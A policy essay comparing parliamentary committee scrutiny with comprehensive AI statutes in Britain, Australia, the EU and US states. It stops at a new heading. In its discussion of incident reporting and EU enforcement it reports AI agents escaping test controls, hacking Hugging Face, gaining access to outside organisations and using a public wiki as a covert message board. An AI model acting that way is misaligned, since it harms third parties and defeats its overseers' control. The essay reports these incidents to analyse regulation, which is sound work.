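# Standing parliamentary committees as an alternative to comprehensive AI laws

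## What legislative committees and AI laws each do

Parliaments do much of their work through committees, small groups of members who study a subject for the whole chamber and report back to it. A standing committee lasts for a whole parliament or longer, while a temporary committee is set up for one inquiry and ends when it reports. A comprehensive AI statute, by contrast, is a single law that places binding duties on AI developers or users across the whole economy, as the European Union's AI Act does.

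Some countries, including Britain, have not passed a comprehensive AI law. They rely instead on existing regulators, voluntary commitments from AI companies and scrutiny by parliament. This raises the question of whether a permanent committee can do the work of such a law, especially for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including unreleased ones.

Committee names vary between countries and can mislead. Britain calls its permanent committees select committees, whereas in Australia a select committee is temporary. The House of Commons also long used "standing committee" for ad hoc groups that went through individual bills, as Norton recounts in *Departmental Select Committees*. The argument here depends on how long a committee lasts, so the British departmental select committees count as standing committees.

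### How a standing committee works

The present British system dates from 25 June 1979, when the Commons voted by 248 to 12 to appoint 12 committees, each to examine the spending, administration and policy of a government department. The House wrote the committees into its standing orders, which are its permanent rules. This was a deliberate change from the 1960s, when specialist committees depended on the goodwill of ministers. Norton cites the Agriculture Committee, which met Foreign Office opposition over an inquiry that touched on Europe. The committee lapsed after two years, and the government had not replied to any of its reports.

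A permanent Commons committee carries over from one parliament to the next, but its members do not, as the Institute for Government's *Select committees* explains. An election stops every open committee inquiry in the Commons, and draft reports that members have not yet agreed stay unpublished. The new members then decide whether to resume the work.

A departmental committee has up to 11 members, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. All are backbenchers (MPs who hold no government post). Other MPs elect the chair. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which now runs the main Commons inquiry into AI safety, has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, so the governing party has a majority.

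Each committee chooses the subjects of its inquiries within its remit, and some ask the public for ideas. The Science and Technology Committee's *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026) describes one such exercise, which drew more than 300 responses. AI was among the leading themes, and the exercise led to an inquiry into low-energy computing. But AI has to compete with other subjects for a committee's time. In spring 2026 an unofficial listing, Beyond the Vote's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee*, showed 31 open pieces of work for that committee, some of them single hearings, on subjects including phone theft, hair and beauty products, and asteroids.

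Next the committee usually publishes a call for evidence, a set of questions that anyone may answer in writing. Members and their staff use the answers to choose witnesses and prepare questions for the hearings, which are normally public. On 22 September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), that it had written to the four companies, and they appeared on 13 October. The witness list for that day, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), shows three panels an hour apart: four AI specialists, then a policy executive from each company, then the director of the AI Security Institute (the government body that tests frontier models) with two senior officials. The order was meant to let members put testimony straight to the companies, which they did after former employees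 of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns.

The committee then agrees a report, generally by consensus, though UK Parliament notes that members sometimes need a vote. Chairs aim for unanimity because a report that all parties back carries more weight. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

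The government then issues its response, a formal reply stating which recommendations it accepts. British governments have undertaken to reply within two months where possible, which puts the reply to the November report in mid-January 2027. The Institute for Government observes that they often take longer. They don't have to accept the recommendations. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) states that a committee "can't require anyone to act".

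A committee that is dissatisfied with the reply can publish it with comments, call the minister back or seek a debate in the chamber. Committees differ in how far they pursue the matter, and many inquiries end with the response. The AI inquiry has a less usual design, which is sensible only for a committee that expects to exist in two years' time. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee undertook to keep the inquiry open as individual pieces of work conclude, to issue separate calls for evidence on narrow questions and to track what happens to its recommendations.

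### Three kinds of committee and whom they address

Committees that examine a policy field are the most familiar kind, and the example above is one of them. Most follow a government department, so a reorganisation of government can take away their subject. Until September 2026 the main Commons committee for AI was the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In July the government closed the department of the same name, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AI strategy and the AI Security Institute would move to the Cabinet Office. The committee continued under its older name, the Science and Technology Committee, with an official remit covering only the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The committee still describes its job as including science and technology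 policy across government. The long-term AI inquiry now belongs to a committee that shadows the business department, and the AI Security Institute, which tests the models, answers to the Cabinet Office.

A parliament can avoid this by giving a committee a theme instead of a department. Ireland's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence looks at the use of AI in every department. Its initial mandate is two and a half years, which puts it between a temporary committee and a standing one. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026) records an early Irish conclusion that scrutiny of AI is continuing work and that a permanent committee may suit it best. Ireland is also subject to the EU AI Act, so its committee works alongside a comprehensive law.

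Other committees check delegated legislation, which consists of binding rules that a minister or agency makes under powers granted by statute. Their work is narrower and more technical. In Britain, one Commons committee considers whether such rules are properly drafted, and a House of Lords committee reports on whether a bill would give ministers too much power to make them. Both are separate from the committees that examine policy. The Hansard Society's *Select Committees* (2019) points out that many other parliaments divide the work differently. Canada's Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, for instance, follows developments in its field and also examined the country's proposed AI act.

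Temporary committees study a single question and then disband. The Australian Senate set one up in March 2024 on the adoption of AI. It held six public hearings and reported that November, recommending legislation on high-risk uses, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). Such a committee can give a subject its full attention, but once it has reported, someone else must press the government to respond. Perhaps for that reason, a permanent Australian committee, the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, recommended in February 2025 that parliament create an oversight committee dedicated to AI.

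A policy committee reports to the chamber and addresses its recommendations mainly to the government. A committee that checks delegated legislation also reports to the chamber, for the attention of the minister who wrote the rule, and in some parliaments the chamber can then cancel the rule. A temporary committee reports to the chamber that created it. None of these committees can place a duty on a company. They can question its executives in public and recommend that it change its conduct, but the company can refuse to change.

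### What a comprehensive AI statute contains

A statute binds companies directly. It first defines which systems and firms it covers, then sets out the firms' duties, such as testing a system before sale or keeping records of how it works. A regulator checks that firms comply and imposes or seeks penalties when they do not. Many statutes also set dates by which the government or the legislature must review the act in case it no longer fits the technology.

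Brazil's Bill 2338, which its Senate approved in December 2024, has most of these parts. It would impose strict rules on AI systems that could affect public safety or fundamental rights and create a new authority to enforce them. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of 2022, which never became law, also included criminal provisions against reckless use.

A framework law is a lighter form that sets aims, powers and duties, and leaves ministers or agencies to write the detailed rules later as delegated legislation. A bill that Bahrain's Shura Council approved in April 2024 is partly of this type because it would require each minister to make AI rules for their own sector.

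The Brazilian bill classifies AI mainly by how people use it. A law for frontier AI would also have to cover how developers train, contain and release their models. In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the British arrangements, which give a fair idea of what such a law would contain. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. It has no statutory power to gain access to a model, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and too little control over training and over companies' internal use of a model before release. Developers don't have to supply safety evidence before a release or report serious incidents afterwards. The state lacks powers to halt a deployment. Safeguards are too weak for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The last two gaps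 concern liability for damage and protection for whistleblowers.

Incident reporting shows the practical difference between committees and AI laws. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of what was still the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then planned to ask the companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting, and in November it named the lack of such a requirement as a gap. This scrutiny took place in public within about four months and needed no new law, but it did not oblige companies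 to report incidents. To create that obligation, the government would have to accept the committee's recommendation, and parliament would probably have to legislate.

A statute with a reporting duty would have required the developer to notify a regulator or face a penalty, whatever ministers thought, provided the statute applied to that developer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

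To close the ten gaps, the committee asked for several measures together, including targeted legislation and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It did not offer its own scrutiny as a solution. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar view. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the existing law patchy and confused, with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. That committee wanted a new AI law and an oversight body with real powers, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. These requests count against the idea that committees make a statute unnecessary, but not decisively, because proposing laws is part of a committee's job. The government had not committed either way. In September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the business committee's chair that he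 was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Frontier AI is hard for both laws and committees to deal with. Capabilities change within months, so a law may regulate, or a committee may report on, models that companies have already replaced. Even experts disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs. A few companies hold much of the evidence that could settle such disputes, and they currently share it with the British government only voluntarily.

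### Three positions and five points of dispute

Supporters of committee oversight argue that standing committees, together with existing regulators and voluntary commitments, can replace a comprehensive statute. Those who want binding law first reply that committees have little to scrutinize until companies are legally required to disclose, to test and, if necessary, to stop. A third camp wants a framework law now and detailed rules later, with committees checking those rules as ministers or agencies write them.

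The three camps disagree on five points. The first is influence, or how often governments change policy because a committee has asked them to. The second is speed, or whether a committee can examine a new risk and report in time to be useful. The third is knowledge, since legislators must understand systems that few people outside the developers have been able to study. The fourth is independence, since both the companies and the government of the day have reasons to want a friendly committee. The fifth is compulsion, which covers what a committee can force a witness to hand over and what it can do when a company refuses.

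## The case for committee oversight in place of a comprehensive statute

Hardly anyone has proposed that a parliamentary committee should replace an AI law outright. The case for doing so combines arguments from two groups. Some governments have decided against a single AI law and rely on existing regulators. Some parliamentarians have asked for a permanent committee on AI or digital technology, but alongside new legislation. The governments' reasons for not legislating and the parliamentarians' reasons for continuous scrutiny make a stronger case together than either group has made alone.

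### Governments that decided against a single law

Britain regulates AI mainly through the bodies that already oversee the fields where people use it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to parliament of 23 February, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said that most AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use" because AI is a general-purpose technology with many applications. He said the government would help regulators build up their capabilities and would go further where the evidence called for it. His examples of going further were narrow: new offences for AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, and a review of how chatbots fit under existing online safety law.

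British ministers have never ruled out a law for frontier AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report* (2025) contains the government's reply to an earlier inquiry into AI governance. According to Radmore, in *Government responds on governance of AI*, ministers agreed in the reply that AI needed specific legislation. They promised to consult shortly on a law for the few organisations developing the most powerful models, and to give the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) a statutory basis. Narayan's answer thirteen months later included neither plan.

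Australia came closer to a broad law, with its industry department developing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Parliament of Australia's *Policy and regulatory environment* describes this work as the department's key AI project for the whole economy. However, the National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and regulators instead.

In both countries, then, regulators are responsible for what a comprehensive statute would otherwise cover. Someone has to check whether they are meeting that responsibility, and this is the committees' role.

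### Parliamentarians who asked for a permanent committee

The British proposal goes back to March 2019. A House of Lords committee had counted 13 bodies with some responsibility for the online world (House of Lords Library, 2022). It recommended a new authority to co-ordinate them and a joint committee of both Houses to question that authority. The government replied that new committees were a matter for parliament.

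The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee returned to the idea in December 2021. Its report *Digital Regulation* points out that no single select committee could follow digital regulation across departments and industries. Online safety, for instance, involves the competition authority (because users need to be able to leave an unsafe platform), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator. A joint committee could question all of them about the same problem, examine the relevant delegated legislation and recommend changes to their powers. Will Hayter of the Competition and Markets Authority welcomed the prospect, telling the Lords committee that good questions from parliament help "keep us on our toes".

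A temporary committee on the draft Online Safety Bill made much the same recommendation. It also wanted the new body to consider emerging technologies and whistleblower testimony, and to report every year on what should change.

Ministers at first encouraged the idea. Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, favoured a joint committee to oversee the communications regulator's new powers. Her junior minister, Chris Philp, thought continuing scrutiny was especially worthwhile where regulators had wide freedom to interpret broad principles. But the UK government rejected the proposal in March 2022. Its *Government Response to the Report of the Joint Committee* (2022) cites "real risks of duplication" with existing committees, which ministers considered well placed to do the work.

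One of those existing committees, the DCMS Committee, agreed. Its *Committee calls for clarity on plans for new joint committee* (2022) quotes its chair, Julian Knight, calling the new body "unnecessary and costly". The committee was not neutral, because it shadowed the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and stood to lose part of its remit. The government's reply also became weaker in 2026, when the science department closed and the committee that shadowed it lost its official remit for AI. A joint committee on digital regulation would have kept that remit.

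In March 2025, Australia's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which examines government spending, called for a statutory Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies. It had begun an inquiry in September 2024 after auditors found that 36 public bodies had adopted some form of emerging technology, most of them without policies to govern its use. According to the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, every bill on these technologies would go to the new committee automatically, and the committee would report each year on AI in the federal government. The government would also need the committee's approval to make or amend legislative rules on AI, to change the rules for public sector use, and to fill statutory posts directly related to the technology.

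The power to refuse approval would be a legislative veto, which would let a committee block an executive action without parliament passing a new law. The British proposals included no such power, but Australia has precedents. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Report 513* (2025) reproduces laws under which the committee approves rules on the annual reports of public bodies, as well as the appointments of the Auditor-General and the Parliamentary Budget Officer. The committee has 14 days to decide on an appointment and can extend that to 44. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the proposal as approved. In 2024 the committee took 35 days to approve a new budget officer. These precedents suggest that a committee can hold such a veto without halting government.

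This is the strongest form of committee oversight that anyone in either country has proposed, and it would itself require an act of parliament. That act would bind the government but place no duties on AI companies. The Australian members also asked the government, in the same report, to consider standalone AI legislation, so they did not see this oversight as a substitute for such duties.

The House of Representatives expects a government to reply to a committee report within six months. Nine months after this report, the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Government Response* page still listed no reply, although a joint committee on AI followed in 2026. The Senate's target is three months. Its temporary committee on AI reported in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months later.

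### Why scrutiny might work better than a statute

The first argument for doing without a comprehensive law is that legislators must define what it covers before they know which risks will matter most. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

Legal scholars call the wider difficulty the pacing problem, a term that Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used in the title of a 2011 book they edited. Technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can revise their rules, so existing rules become outdated and new ones arrive late. David Collingridge described a related dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, society can change its course easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, changing course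 has become slow and expensive.

AI changes so quickly that the problem of law falling behind technology is severe. At a hearing in July 2026, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the minister Blair McDougall warned that a firm trying to adopt AI may understand it one week but can expect a new model to overturn that understanding within a couple of months. Someone drafting a legal definition of a dangerous model has the same difficulty, and a bill takes much longer than a couple of months to pass.

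The pacing problem is an argument against detailed definitions more than against legislation itself. Legislators can write a duty in general terms and leave the particulars to a regulator. The Bank of England did something similar in its 2023 principles on how banks should manage the risks of their models, which it drafted with AI in mind but did not tie to any technology. Collingridge's dilemma also implies that waiting is risky. The Australian audit committee shared the worry about speed and concluded that government should act sooner. In the Parliament of Australia's *Chair's foreword*, Linda Burney expressed "very grave concern" that AI would outpace the government's ability to put effective frameworks in place unless the government did so immediately.

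A committee can respond to an unfamiliar risk without defining it first, whereas a legislature that intends to impose penalties needs to know fairly precisely what it is punishing. Committee members can agree on a new inquiry within a week, take evidence on whatever seems to be going wrong, and drop the subject if it turns out to be unimportant. The Australian inquiry into public sector AI held two public hearings and reported less than six months after its launch. Some inquiries take longer, but a committee can still begin one while the facts are uncertain.

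Supporters can also argue that most of the necessary legal powers already exist. A bank that uses AI to assess loans is still subject to banking rules. If a regulator has been slow to apply those rules to AI, a new statute may add little, because the regulator may be just as slow to use its new powers. A committee can summon the regulator, ask which powers it has and why it has not used them, and publish the answers. If the regulator says it lacks a power, parliament learns where a law is needed.

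This preparation should improve any law that follows. Committee members come from several parties, hear from critics as well as companies, and test the government's reasoning before ministers have publicly committed to a draft. British ministers incorporated 66 recommendations from the temporary joint committee into the bill that became the Online Safety Act. However, that committee was examining a bill the government had already drafted, so its success is evidence for committees as a stage in lawmaking. Baroness Kidron, one of its members, wanted a new parliamentary committee to provide continuing oversight under the bill.

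Finally, a committee's mistakes do little harm. A government can ignore a bad recommendation immediately, whereas a bad statute binds companies until parliament finds time to amend it. This matters most when little is known and errors are likely. But a government can ignore a good recommendation just as easily. In 2024–25 the Australian audit committee was due 97 responses to its recommendations, including some left over from earlier years, and received 55.

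Low cost is also a weaker argument where the harm is irreversible. If a committee fails to persuade ministers to tighten the rules on AI in lending, ministers can still do so a year later and compensate the customers who lost out. But nobody can recall the copies of a dangerous model's weights if ministers were not persuaded to restrict the release.

### The Treasury Committee and AI in finance

Financial services are a favourable test of the argument because the regulators are powerful and a permanent committee already questions them. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry, began its inquiry in February 2025 and reported on 20 January 2026, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). It examined whether the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers,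 were doing enough about the risks of AI. It concluded that all three were taking a "wait and see" approach.

The committee asked the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests of whether firms could survive a hypothetical market shock driven by AI. It also asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who within a firm should answer for harm that AI causes.

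The committee's most pointed request was for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Under British rules, these are suppliers outside the financial sector whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Once the Treasury designates a supplier, the financial regulators can oversee the services it provides to the sector. The regulators had published their final rules in November 2024, but more than a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The committee also asked the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, to press the Treasury if progress stalled.

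The replies came out on 16 April, just under three months after the report. *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that all three authorities denied taking that approach. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI but did not promise a separate AI stress test. She described scenarios that would inform the Bank's wider stress testing, and work to include AI in tests of firms' cyber defences and operations. The Bank was also developing simulations with foreign counterparts to see whether AI trading agents might all move in the same direction and deepen a crisis.

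The FCA pointed largely to existing work, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It had set out in 2024 how its rules on consumers and senior managers applied to AI, and ran an environment where firms could test AI on real-world datasets. A review of AI's effects on retail finance into the 2030s was under way. The Treasury was gathering evidence and expected to make its first designation decisions during 2026. That matched the committee's deadline but did not commit the Treasury to designating any AI company.

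It is hard to say how much of this the committee caused. Breeden's letter lists a discussion paper from 2022 and the model principles from 2023, which both predate the inquiry. An analysis of AI and financial stability followed in April 2025, and a forum with industry in May. Both came after the inquiry opened, so officials may have acted partly because they expected scrutiny, an effect political scientists call anticipated reactions. But the Bank had been working on AI for years, so the timing is weak evidence of the committee's influence. Even on designation, where the committee's pressure looks most effective, the Bank had reported in December 2025 that preparations were advancing.

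The committee still got three authorities to state publicly what they were doing about AI, which recommendations they would follow only in part, and when the Treasury expected to use a power that had gone unused. Members can hold them to those answers at the next hearing. None of this required a new law, and parliament probably could not have passed one in the same three months.

### Where no regulator has the powers

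The obvious objection is that finance is exceptional, because parliament has already passed laws that let the Bank and the FCA set rules for firms, demand information from them and hold named managers responsible. The regime for critical third parties also rests on statute. The Treasury Committee could complain about an unused power only because an earlier parliament had created it, so on this reading the committee was helping existing laws to work.

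Frontier developers have no equivalent regulator in Britain, and the AI Security Institute needs their consent to test a model. A committee can ask the institute's director why it has not tested a particular unreleased model. If the developer refused, the institute has no legal power that the committee could urge it to use.

Regulation at the point of use has a similar limit. It begins when a bank, hospital or other user starts using a system, but some of the most serious frontier risks arise earlier, while the developer is training a model or using it internally. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, escaped from a test. No sector regulator would naturally have been supervising that test, because the agents were not yet providing a service in any sector.

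The critical third parties regime comes closest to filling this gap. Breeden confirmed that an AI provider could fall under it if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. Regulators could then examine how well those services would withstand disruption, but they would have no general mandate to ask whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon, or whether its developer could keep it under control.

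Supporters reasonably reply that parliament can fill each gap with a short law and leave the rest to regulators and committees. Britain took this approach to AI tools for generating child abuse material. The law for frontier developers that ministers promised in January 2025 would have been another example, since it would have covered only a handful of companies. This reply answers the claim that Britain needs a law on the scale of the EU AI Act, but it also means that, for frontier AI, parliament would have to create the legal powers before a committee could press anyone to use them.

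## The case for binding law first

Those who want binding law first argue that as long as a developer can refuse a test or keep an accident secret, a committee will learn little beyond what the company chooses to tell it.

### Who wants a statute, and why

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, argued in July 2026 that "testing models before they are released is key to reducing risk" (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). She said that under the EU's AI Act, advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the European market.

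California's legislators made safety reporting compulsory when they passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. According to the law's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, settled for less than he first wanted after the governor vetoed his stricter bill in 2024.

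The EU already has a binding AI law, and campaigners want the Commission to use it. In November 2026, three policy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories cited incidents in which AI systems had escaped control and attacked European computer systems. They asked the Commission to follow up its requests for information with "the full escalation ladder, from evaluations to market removal and fines". Uuk (2026) summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* for the Future of Life Institute, which itself campaigns for AI regulation.

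Some parliamentary committees agree that scrutiny is not enough. The Australian Senate committee that investigated AI asked for a statute, as did two British committees in autumn 2026.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of frontier developers

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, but one part covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

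Frontier models face stricter duties. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of it becoming clear that the model will. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the risks that developers must address: chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI.

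Article 55 of the act requires these developers to evaluate their models, including through deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports. A developer has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

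The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the office's main powers. The office can demand documents, gain access to a model and test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. Before giving such an order, it usually holds a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, or giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

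These powers would fill several of the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in Britain. The AI Office does not need the developer's consent to test a model that the act covers, and the EU also requires incident reports and can halt a deployment. However, the act does not settle who pays for damage, and how far it applies to training and internal testing is disputed.

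The act also applies to foreign companies, because its duties depend on where a company offers a model, not where it is based. British legislators could do the same. But a developer could then withhold its models from Britain, which would be a greater risk for Britain than for the much larger EU market.

### Lighter laws in California and New York

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about such risks.

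A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for the largest developers, and no state agency can inspect models to the extent that the AI Office can.

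The Californian law is light in design, but it requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months. Regulation at the point of use does not cover this stage of development.

But the law defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 would not have met that test. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only under conditions that might not have applied either. A company could comply fully with a reporting law without having to report the kind of event that most worries the law's supporters.

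New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it has no enforcement record.

### How long a duty lasts

Supporters of legislation also argue that a legal duty will stay in force after the people who created it leave office. A committee can lose interest in AI after an election or a change of chair, and a minister can drop a promise even sooner, as seems to have happened with the British plan to consult on a frontier AI law.

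In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the US government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, without needing a vote in Congress. By contrast, the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, although a new Parliament and Commission had taken office since the act became law.

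Opponents of a statutory duty have to win a vote to remove it, usually after a public debate, whereas they may only have to wait for the next election to end a committee's inquiry. A legislature can still repeal or weaken a statute, and Congress could override the state laws with a federal one.

### Whether the EU's delays prove the critics right

The AI Act's history strongly supports critics who cite the pacing problem. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began a year later, but the Commission could not investigate developers or fine them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Enforcement against frontier developers therefore became possible more than five years after the first draft.

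By then the EU had already postponed other parts of the act. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), dated 19 November, proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, such as AI that employers use to choose between job applicants. The technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and national authorities were also behind. By March 2026, more than seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for market surveillance, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

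The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission. Companies that had prepared early gained nothing, and others may conclude that it is sensible to wait for a postponement when they face the next deadline.

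The same episode also counts against the idea that a statute is too rigid to correct. The EU took just over eight months to change a law that binds 27 countries. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments of the same name, finds that legislators rolled back nothing already in force. They also added two prohibitions, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on those that create sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

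Eight months is still a long time in frontier AI, and a postponement is easier to agree on than a new duty on powerful companies. The new prohibitions had little organised opposition, so they are weak evidence that legislators could tighten the rules for frontier models as quickly. The EU's experience does show that legislators can correct a comprehensive law without starting again. It also weakens the argument from permanence, because legislators could weaken the law just as easily.

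The delays did not affect the duties for frontier developers, which are fairly general. They require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leave the details of how to do so to the code of practice. The high-risk rules were delayed because they depended on detailed standards and on authorities in every member state. A country that wants a law only for frontier AI could avoid much of the delay by leaving out the high-risk rules.

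### Enforcement against frontier developers so far

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not fined a frontier developer or opened a formal investigation into one, but it had used its power to demand information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the office.

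The harder cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed that more than 700 agents had escaped its controls during the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents, in which its models had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October. Uuk adds that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

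The statute's clearest practical advantage so far is that, when the voluntary evidence proved inadequate, the AI Office could demand more and threaten a fine for an incomplete reply. The British business committee questioned the same two companies in the same month and, unlike the AI Office, did so in public. By early December the Commission was "currently assessing the replies", according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter said formal investigations could open in December or January.

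Such an investigation would face a serious legal obstacle. Article 2(8) of the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Faisal reports that Commission officials believe the exemption no longer protects a company once an escaped agent causes effects outside the laboratory, for instance on Hugging Face's users in the EU. Lawyers dispute this. The exemption may also be harder to invoke for a model already on sale, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship.

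If the companies win this argument, the most comprehensive AI law in the world will have failed to cover one of the first serious accidents with frontier AI. Legislators who want a law to cover training and internal use would then have to name both explicitly. The gap would not be a reason to prefer committees, which have even less power over internal tests.

The record on incident reporting is also mixed. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, according to 高. But OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the act, according to an earlier story linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI sent the notice after the post appeared.

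In a separate case, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said it had received an incident report but would not say when. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. The legal duty led to a report, but outsiders cannot tell whether it arrived on time.

### Whether an unenforced law gives false assurance

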